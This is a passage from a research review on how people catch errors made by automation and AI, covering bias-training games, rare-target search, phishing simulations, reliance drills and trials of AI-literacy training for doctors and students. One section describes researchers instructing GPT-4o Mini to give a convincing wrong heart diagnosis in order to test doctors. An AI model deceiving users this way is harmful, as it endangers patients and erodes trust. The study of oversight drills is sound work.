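The students' written reasons do not settle the question either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), which is consistent with reduced confirmation bias. But they did not give significantly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08), and they paid no more attention to temperature, the fact on which the right answer depended. Both should have increased if the game had taught them to search harder for evidence against racing. The researchers acknowledge that the students may also have written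 reasons that justified a decision they had already made.

### How independent and how general is the evidence?

The people who built the games also did much of the testing. Morewedge was on the Leidos team and is an author of both the laboratory experiments and the business-school study. The team wrote or helped write the questions that measured the biases, so players could have improved partly because the practice problems resembled the test.

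The first experiment tested players on six types of question about confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Players also improved on the other three, and after eight weeks they were still 0.65 of a standard deviation better than before training. An outside group reanalysed the data from the laboratory experiments and confirmed the results, which rules out errors in the analysis but not weaknesses in the test. A different game against cognitive biases passed a stricter check, in which independent evaluators used their own questions, which the game's developers had never seen.

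In the racing case, students made one decision on paper with no money at stake. The researchers wrote in PsyPost in 2024 that their findings were limited to a single field experiment and that others needed to replicate the effect in other areas. Creative Technologies nevertheless advertises a "19% improvement in real-world decision-making" on its sales page, *MISSING*.

Research on expertise also gives reason to doubt that an hour of play improves judgement in general. Morewedge and colleagues mention that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. If the benefits of years of practice with excellent feedback do not carry over to general knowledge, a short game would have to be unusually effective to improve judgement broadly. Sellier and colleagues suggest that practising one lesson on varied problems may explain why their game's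 benefits did carry over, but they have not tested this.

### What overseers could learn from such games

The lesson about the cake applies directly to some oversight decisions. If a plant operator's aid attributes low flow to a blocked valve, she learns little by checking the flow meter again, because a leak would also lower the flow. She should first check a reading that could prove the aid wrong, such as the upstream pressure. A game that taught her to look for such readings might therefore reduce commission errors.

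The game would probably do less to reduce omission errors, because players don't have to watch a set of gauges for an hour while doing something else, and an operator cannot test a diagnosis that the aid has failed to make. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors.

A game could also teach people to distrust a useful shortcut. Flach, Hale and colleagues (2012) based the approach in *Approaches to Cognitive Bias in Serious Games for Critical Thinking* on the idea that such shortcuts can be valuable in some circumstances. Accepting the output of a very reliable machine can be a useful shortcut. None of the Sirius experiments described here gave players a mixture of right and wrong machine outputs, so they cannot show whether players would become better overseers or merely reject more outputs.

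Games about AI output are at an earlier stage. For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *AI Education Through Serious Games*, Vrijdag (2026) tested a game with 30 people aged 60 to 85. They learnt five tips for spotting AI-generated images and videos, then sorted 20 items into generated and authentic. They got 12.2 right on average, when guessing would give about 10. Nearly all enjoyed the game, and their confidence rose significantly. But Vrijdag did not test their accuracy before they played and had no control group, so the players may have gained confidence without gaining skill. Spotting a generated photograph is also a different task from finding a mistake in an AI system's diagnosis or code. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a game about finding such mistakes against a control group.

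## Do test cases hidden in live work keep reviewers alert?

Hidden test cases are a good way to measure how often reviewers miss errors. If the cases are frequent enough, they also make reviewers more willing to report a problem, but this usually leads to more false alarms. It is much less certain that they help reviewers tell a real problem from a harmless case. Simulated phishing has the best evidence of any workplace version, and it lowered employees' failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points in a large randomised trial.

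These tests arrive unannounced during real work and can continue for as long as the job does, whereas failure exposure comes before people start to rely on a system.

### Why people miss rare targets

Very few of the bags that an airport screener sees contain a weapon, and only about 0.3 per cent of routine mammograms show a cancer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity itself makes people miss things. Volunteers searching artificial images of baggage missed about 30 per cent of the targets when 1 per cent of the images contained one, roughly four times the rate when half of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It seems to get worse as targets become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very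 poor at spotting the rarest items.

People who rarely find a target require more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

Most of the low-prevalence effect is a change in the response criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets (1 to 30 per cent of images) to one with common targets (40 to 60 per cent). The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.80, because small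 studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished, but its direction is hardly in doubt. The analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

A higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. To keep the total cost of her errors as low as possible, a reviewer should reject an output only if the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one:

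(share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If half of the outputs are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should reject an output when the signs she sees are more likely in a wrong output than in a correct one. If only 2 per cent are wrong, those signs should be more than 49 times as likely in a wrong output, so she should accept most outputs that look slightly odd. But if a miss is also 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1. If reviewers set their threshold by how rarely they find errors, low error rates therefore do the most damage in jobs like cancer screening, where a miss can cause great harm.

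Feedback can make this worse. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion shifted more when people learnt after every image whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer of AI output who seldom learns whether she was right may therefore not become as lenient as a laboratory volunteer. The pooled experiments covered only visual search, so their numbers may not apply to people who check text or code.

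### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, while having two people search together or forcing them to respond more slowly did not help.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage. They first practised on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then searched, without feedback, 1,000 images of which only 2 per cent contained one. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images into this search, with targets in half of the images, and gave feedback on those. The volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. However, they also raised more false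 alarms, because they kept using the threshold for reporting a target that suited the inserted blocks. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, stayed about the same.

Two later experiments with professionals had better results. One tested specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and the other tested airport screeners (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners searched five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many threats. They were better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Sensitivity also rose in both experiments. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had lowered the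 professionals' sensitivity, so the bursts could restore it, whereas in the 2007 experiment rarity had changed only the criterion.

The benefit wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts added 400 images to the 1,000 people already had to search. A hospital could hardly ask its radiologists to read 40 per cent more scans, but an airport might manage a short burst at the start of a shift.

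### Planting targets among the real cases

Chen and Howe tried to plant targets without adding to the workload. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe had one volunteer instead of two do the first reading of each image, and used the time saved to show that volunteer extra images, all containing a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. The volunteers knew that the researchers had planted these targets, and got feedback only on those.

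In the first experiment, which used letters as targets, people found more of the real targets and probably raised more false alarms. There was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. The false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

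That conclusion is sensible for mammography, but the experiments compared planted targets with a second reader. They do not show that planted targets are useless where an organisation has only one reviewer per case. Only 14 students did the initial reading in each experiment, so a modest gain in sensitivity could also have gone undetected.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare letter T among Ls. People missed fewer of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in images with known targets. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the planted target, while the criterion and the number of items they inspected did not change. When people had to look for two rare letters, each became easier to find in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it.

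This is real improvement, but it is a narrow one, like the Berlin students' gain from practising on missed alarms.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener knows that this happens but not when. If she marks the bag as suspect, the screen shows that the threat was fictional, and she checks the bag again in case it also contains a real one. If she lets it through, she sees a message that she missed a projected threat. The software records the result either way.

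Projected threats let an airport measure how well screeners detect weapons. This is otherwise nearly impossible, because real weapons are rare and nobody finds out about most of those that screeners miss. The airport knows which images contained a projected threat, and it can estimate false alarms from the ordinary bags, nearly all of which are harmless. It can then calculate both sensitivity and the criterion.

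Measuring a screener's hit rate precisely takes many projected threats. A screener who catches 160 of 200 has a hit rate of 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. After 25 threats the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to distinguish a good screener from a mediocre one. Researchers could also use these scores to find out which working conditions cause misses. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, examines the effects of time on task and includes a four-month field study of screeners.

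There is much less good evidence that projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons. Rising scores on projected images would not prove it, because screeners may learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library or notice that a projected gun looks slightly pasted on. In a simulated luggage search, people who practised for five sessions became better at recognising knives but did worse when unfamiliar ones appeared. A fair test would send inspectors through checkpoints with dummy weapons and compare the detection rates of screeners who had worked with projection and similar screeners who had not.

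Occasional projections also may not counteract the low-prevalence effect. If the software added a threat to one bag in 50, targets would still be as rare as in the 2007 experiment, where people needed bursts of frequent targets to keep their miss rate down. To change screeners' expectations, an airport would have to project threats far more often and accept longer queues.

### A trial of simulated phishing

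Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a page of advice. This resembles a drill for people who review AI output, because in both cases a known fake arrives among mostly genuine items.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of this method. In 2023, 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training, which was either a page to read or an interactive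 exercise, and either general or about the email that had fooled them.

The table shows the share of people who clicked on each email for five of the ten emails, and the average for all ten. The figures for trained employees are averages of the four groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
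| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The trained groups did better by 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between emails and for earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 per cent. Training therefore helped slightly, but the choice of email mattered far more. Whether people clicked was not significantly related to how recently they had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course on computer security.

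The gap was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw it, a median of 10 per cent in each exercise. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. If the whole gap arose among people who had clicked before, the effect on each of them must have been considerably larger than 1.7 points. But the lesson may have contributed little to that effect. People in the control group never learnt that the email was a test, so the gap could come from the trained group learning that they had been caught. In a smaller trial by Lain and colleagues (2024), which Ho and colleagues cite, employees who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did as well as those who received training, which supports this explanation.

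People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than people who saw one but did not finish it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if careful people were simply more likely to finish their training, people who finished the pages of text should also have done better than those who didn't, but they did not. This only partly answers the objection, because finishing a page of text took one click, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question. The exercise therefore probably selected more strongly for careful people.

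The trial also did not measure whether trained employees became slower to open genuine emails, so the small drop in clicks may only mean that they had become more suspicious of all email.

### Why other phishing studies found larger effects

Most earlier research was more favourable. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the design of those studies. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers gave the material their full attention, in one case for 15 minutes. Quizzes and tests straight after training also showed gains, which in some studies had disappeared one to five months later.

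Other studies followed real employees but had no proper control group. Hillman and colleagues (2023), for example, found that failure rates fell over time. That could easily happen without any learning, because some fake emails are much more convincing than others. If a company sent the email about vacation policy in January and the one about a login in June, its failure rate might fall from 31 to 2 per cent even if it trained nobody. Siadati and colleagues (2017) studied 19,000 employees and tried to adjust statistically for differences between emails. They concluded that training helped, but they had not assigned people to it at random.

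Randomised trials in real workplaces have been much less encouraging. Caputo and colleagues (2014) found no significant benefit from training over three rounds of fake emails. In a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues (2022), trained people did slightly worse than the control group. The San Diego result is one of the better ones from these workplace trials.

The trial was more useful as a measurement. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked on at least one fake email, compared with 10 per cent after the first month, and hundreds who had avoided seven fell for the eighth. A reviewer who passes one hidden test may well fail the next, so an organisation should not certify anyone based on one or two tests.

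### Planting errors in AI advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills, in which an organisation deliberately makes an AI system give bad advice to see whether the user notices. The paper presents phishing simulations as a model for companies that might sell such drills. Other drills, in which an operator orders an AI agent to stop, test a different ability.

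Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance more strictly than most researchers. A person is over-reliant only if she tries to follow AI advice on a problem she would have solved better alone, so missing an error she would also have made herself doesn't count.

Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' emails. The drill has five steps:

1. The organisers decide what kind of error to plant. It should be small enough to escape a careless reader but serious enough to affect a patient's health.
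2. They assess the risks. The email system can block sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills if a message is urgent.
3. They run the drill. In about one email in 1,000, the AI system includes a piece of false medical information. A doctor who tries to send it has failed.
4. They check for side effects, such as anxiety or excessive distrust of the AI system, and debrief the doctor.
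5. They respond to failures, at first by simply telling the doctor. Repeated failures may lead to a course, and widespread ones to a change in how the hospital uses AI.

A person can plant the errors by hand, but it is quicker to instruct the AI system to make them. In an example from the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was instructed to mislead the user convincingly when answering a question about a patient with an unusual heart sound. The correct answer was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, but the model answered that it was a narrowed valve and gave a plausible reason. Such errors may be harder to spot than the system's ordinary ones, because the instruction asks for a convincing explanation. A hospital that used them might therefore overestimate how many real errors its doctors miss.

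If one email in 1,000 contains a planted error, the drill can measure how well a department catches errors, but it provides too few cases to judge a single doctor. A doctor who sends 12,000 of these emails a year would see 12 planted errors. If she caught eight, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 86 per cent. A hundred such doctors would see 1,200 between them, enough to estimate their average rate to within about three percentage points.

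Planting so few errors would also barely change how often doctors expect to find one, so the drill is unlikely to keep them alert the way bursts of frequent targets do. Any effect on alertness would have to come from knowing that tests exist or from the embarrassment of failing one. To change doctors' expectations, a hospital would have to plant errors far more often, and doctors would then spend more of their day correcting planted errors.

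### Harm, deception and distrust

The most serious objection is that a planted error might reach a patient. If a screener misses a projected gun, no harm is done because the bag contains no gun, but false medical advice is dangerous as soon as somebody acts on it. Hunter and colleagues would block the email, check afterwards for harm and correct it. They accept that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for live drills, and would use a separate training environment there. Blocking the email is a good safeguard, but the doctor could still remember the false information and use it with her next patient, so she needs the correction immediately, whether or not she seemed to believe the error.

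The drills also deceive staff, who may become anxious if they think their employer could trick them at any moment. Hunter and colleagues propose monitoring morale and explaining the drills' purpose in a debriefing. An employer can also limit the deception by announcing that tests will occur and keeping only the timing secret. This need not spoil the exercise, since Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets and the volunteers still found more of the real ones. UC San Diego Health likewise told its employees in general terms about the phishing simulations and assured them the results would not affect their jobs. A hospital that wants honest measurements should probably make the same promise, because doctors who fear for their jobs have good reason to warn one another about tests.

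*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) reports that people found more targets after researchers made them believe they had missed more than they really had. An employer who plants errors could also overstate how many staff had missed, but staff who discovered this would have no reason to believe any later feedback.

Doctors might also learn to reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would use the debriefing to explain that AI systems can also catch illnesses that doctors miss. That may help, but explanations alone have a poor record in this field, so the hospital should also check a sample of the drafts that doctors rejected to see how many were correct.

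Staff may also avoid the drills by using AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose explaining to staff that such tools may be unreliable or insecure. This seems optimistic if the drills regularly trick people who use the monitored tool but not those who use other tools. Making the monitored tool clearly more useful and keeping the drills infrequent would probably be more effective.

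### The missing trial

The paper by Hunter and colleagues contains no results from a reliance drill, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run one in live work. It outlines a randomised trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors, plus feedback. If the third group followed less bad advice than the second but got fewer questions right overall, the drill would have made them too suspicious.

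Comparing overall scores is a strength, because phishing trials usually lack this check. But only the third group would learn that somebody had planted errors, so the trial needs another group that receives a short warning and no drill. It would also need to retest the students some weeks later, because a hospital needs the effect to last longer than an hour.

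## Does training help people catch the errors of today's AI?

The trials of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that a course or a short text about AI makes people much better at catching its errors. In the most relevant trial, doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice. But every doctor had taken the training, so we can't tell how much it helped. The most encouraging result comes from a school workshop where students practised judging a chatbot's answers, though the researchers could not assign students to it at random.

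These studies test different interventions. A lecture or text explains how the system works and where it goes wrong, while a warning only reminds people that it can make mistakes. In practice with feedback, people judge actual outputs and then learn whether they were right. Interface aids, such as a coloured light beside a doubtful answer, change what people see but don't train them.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

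Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the doctors' trial between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Twenty-two doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received marked the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

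All 44 participants had completed a course on what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The course had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration.

Doctors offered correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those offered three wrong recommendations scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

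The AI's errors evidently still misled doctors who had twenty hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the trial had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

The trial also had no group that worked without advice, which makes it hard to say how many doctors the errors misled. One group received six correct recommendations and the other only three. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would probably have scored lower than a doctor whose advice was all correct, because she would have had to solve three cases alone.

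An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that this could have a large effect. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors completed a similar exercise. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those who could not, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that much help on half of the cases would by itself lower the average score by about 14 points. The close match with the later trial's result is probably a coincidence, since the two trials tested different doctors, and some of the 22 probably followed wrong advice. But we can't tell from the average score which doctors believed an error and which rejected it and then struggled.

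The earlier trial concluded that doctors need AI education, although it too had trained everybody. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors gained no measurable benefit from access to GPT-4, scoring 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. Training might explain why the Pakistani doctors gained so much more, but they also had far more room to improve, since those without AI scored only 43 per cent.

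Both Pakistani trials illustrate the risk of training doctors to distrust AI too much. If a language model adds 27 points to a doctor's score, a course that taught doctors to ignore it could easily do more harm than the model's errors.

### A traffic light on the screen

In their next study, a preprint titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

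The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups faced the same errors, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the first trial. The markers also scored all six cases, so a doctor who responded to the cues by rejecting everything would have missed out on three correct recommendations. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from doctors becoming more suspicious, though suspicion does less harm in a test where half of the advice is wrong than it would in a hospital.

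The size of the benefit is uncertain. The copy of the registration on DecenTrialz, updated in March 2026, lists 50 participants, but the trial reported 72. Researchers can have good reasons to recruit more people than they planned, but a borderline finding is less reliable if they decide to do so after looking at early results.

The light may also work less well outside the trial. Three other language models would probably detect an error that a researcher had deliberately put into ChatGPT's advice. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models that were trained on much the same text may well make it too. The light would then be green, which would give a doctor who has learnt to trust it another reason not to check the advice.

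The traffic-light cues added something to training, but every doctor who had them had also had AI training. The two trials therefore can't show whether the cues would work as well without training, or whether training adds anything once the cues are there. Answering those questions would take a trial with four groups: training alone, cues alone, both and neither. Without one, the results don't support a hospital paying for better screens instead of courses.

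### A short lesson that made students warier

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. The training text explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of a text, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The control group read only a general introduction. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the training text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

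All the students were then given eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were correct, and the other four looked trustworthy but contained errors that a careful student could find. For each puzzle, students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, solved the puzzle themselves. The analysis covered 19 students who had read the full text and 17 who had read the introduction.

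The test contained both right and wrong answers, so the results show roughly how well each group told them apart. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Right decisions about ChatGPT's answers | 57.2% | 62.5% |

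Students given the full text rejected correct answers nearly twice as often, a statistically significant increase. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. They had apparently become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, like the hypothetical reviewer after drill A. Their sensitivity was lower than the control group's, but with so few students and puzzles that difference could easily be due to chance.

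The study is also too small to rule out a benefit. The text could plausibly have reduced how often people accepted wrong answers by as much as about 27 percentage points, or increased it by as much as about 13. The study tested only a few minutes of reading, so it provides little evidence about a full course.

Students who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a school that evaluated the lesson with a questionnaire would have judged it favourably.

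Taking more time did not clearly improve students' judgement either. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the correct answers rejected more of them. These are only correlations, and students may have spent longer on an answer because they already doubted it.

Earlier texts had done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. To explain the difference, Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in older experiments. Chiang and Yin's text also told people when to be careful, which is more useful than knowing only that errors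 happen. But that can't explain Morrill and Noetel's result, because their text was meant to improve AI literacy in general. One study with 36 students can't settle the disagreement.

### Practice with a chatbot

In the process-control experiments in Berlin, students who had seen an aid fail checked it more carefully than students who had only heard that it might fail. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues applied a similar idea to modern AI in the early 2020s. They proposed an onboarding phase in which people, before they start to rely on a model, practise on examples that show where it does well and badly.

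Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop that included some practice of this kind at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 heard how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and discussed common faults in AI answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They found out at once whether they were right by trying the prompt and judging the answer, then improved the prompt if necessary.

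Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. The workshop had used other subjects, so the test measured how well the lesson carried over to new material. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Nobody told the students that three of the prompts left out important information, which tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

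| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop students rejected more of the bad prompts and hardly any more of the good ones, as we would expect if their judgement had improved, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The evidence was clearer when they judged the chatbot's answers. Their opinions of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been good, and this difference was significant. They also got slightly higher marks for their final answers.

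The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more motivated. A vague answer to an incomplete question is also easier to notice than a confident false answer to a good question, which is what reviewers at work usually need to catch. The result is worth following up with a randomised trial that uses confident false answers and tests people several months after the training.

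Students' reports of their own AI use did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence that a course like the one in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) works. People in that course played the part of a language model in training, then rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs (an average of 55.2 compared with 51.4, among 274 people).

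In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limitations of AI, along with an exercise. Each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate, with the weakest students gaining the most.

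All of the students had heard the lecture, so this comparison measures the effect of the chatbot, not the lecture. Students whose ranking had improved or got worse reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change had made their ranking better or worse.

In an exercise like this, a teacher can at least show the student exactly where the chatbot misled her, because they can compare her first and second rankings with the correct diagnosis.

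### Warnings, sources and highlighted words

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice is easy to add but seems to have very little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice plausible but false statements from AI. It describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026) in which medical students saw either the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes or no notice. The notice made no difference to how far they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

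Warnings can also change attitudes without changing decisions. Spearing and colleagues (2025), cited in the same review, warned people about AI as a source of information before they read false claims written by an AI. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the false claims.

More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of the situations in which an AI system tends to fail, and they became better at detecting its errors across three kinds of task. A reviewer who knows that a transcription tool often confuses the names of two drugs can check those words, whereas one who knows only that the tool is fallible has to check everything or guess. The Berlin students also learnt about particular kinds of failure, and what they learnt did not carry over to other kinds, so describing an AI's known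 weaknesses will probably not help people catch its unknown ones.

Some interface aids make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues first watched people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 instances, and people followed it in nine. In a larger experiment, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from ChatGPT. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw links to sources or explanations with visible contradictions. Blanchard and colleagues think a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

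In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from pictures. They compared a permanent disclaimer with two other aids, which were highlighting of the words for which the model's confidence was low and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each aid reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but the aids generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have, or after ignoring it when it was right. Puppart and Aru read the experiment more favourably and credit the disclaimer with reducing both kinds of error.

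That experiment compared on-screen aids with one another. None of the trials described here gave a course to one group and an on-screen aid to another, or compared a lecture with practice on the same test. The school workshop mixed explanation with practice, so we can't tell which part worked. For now, ranking these methods would mean comparing doctors in Pakistan with schoolchildren in France and Estonia, who did different tasks with different versions of ChatGPT.

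### What professional experience can and cannot do

If a few hours of training achieve little, years of practice might do more. The best-known evidence is a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

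| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. They did no worse than the inexperienced ones when it was right, so they were not simply more suspicious of the AI. But they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

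Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in any system a hospital would buy, and no patient depended on the ratings, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often radiologists are misled at work. The experienced group may also simply have been better at reading mammograms, in which case further training in radiology might help more than training in AI.

Experienced staff can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent with the AI. Explanations and warnings failed to reduce such omission errors among students at a flight console. Nearly all the recent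 trials of training concern wrong advice, so they provide almost no evidence on how to prevent omission errors.

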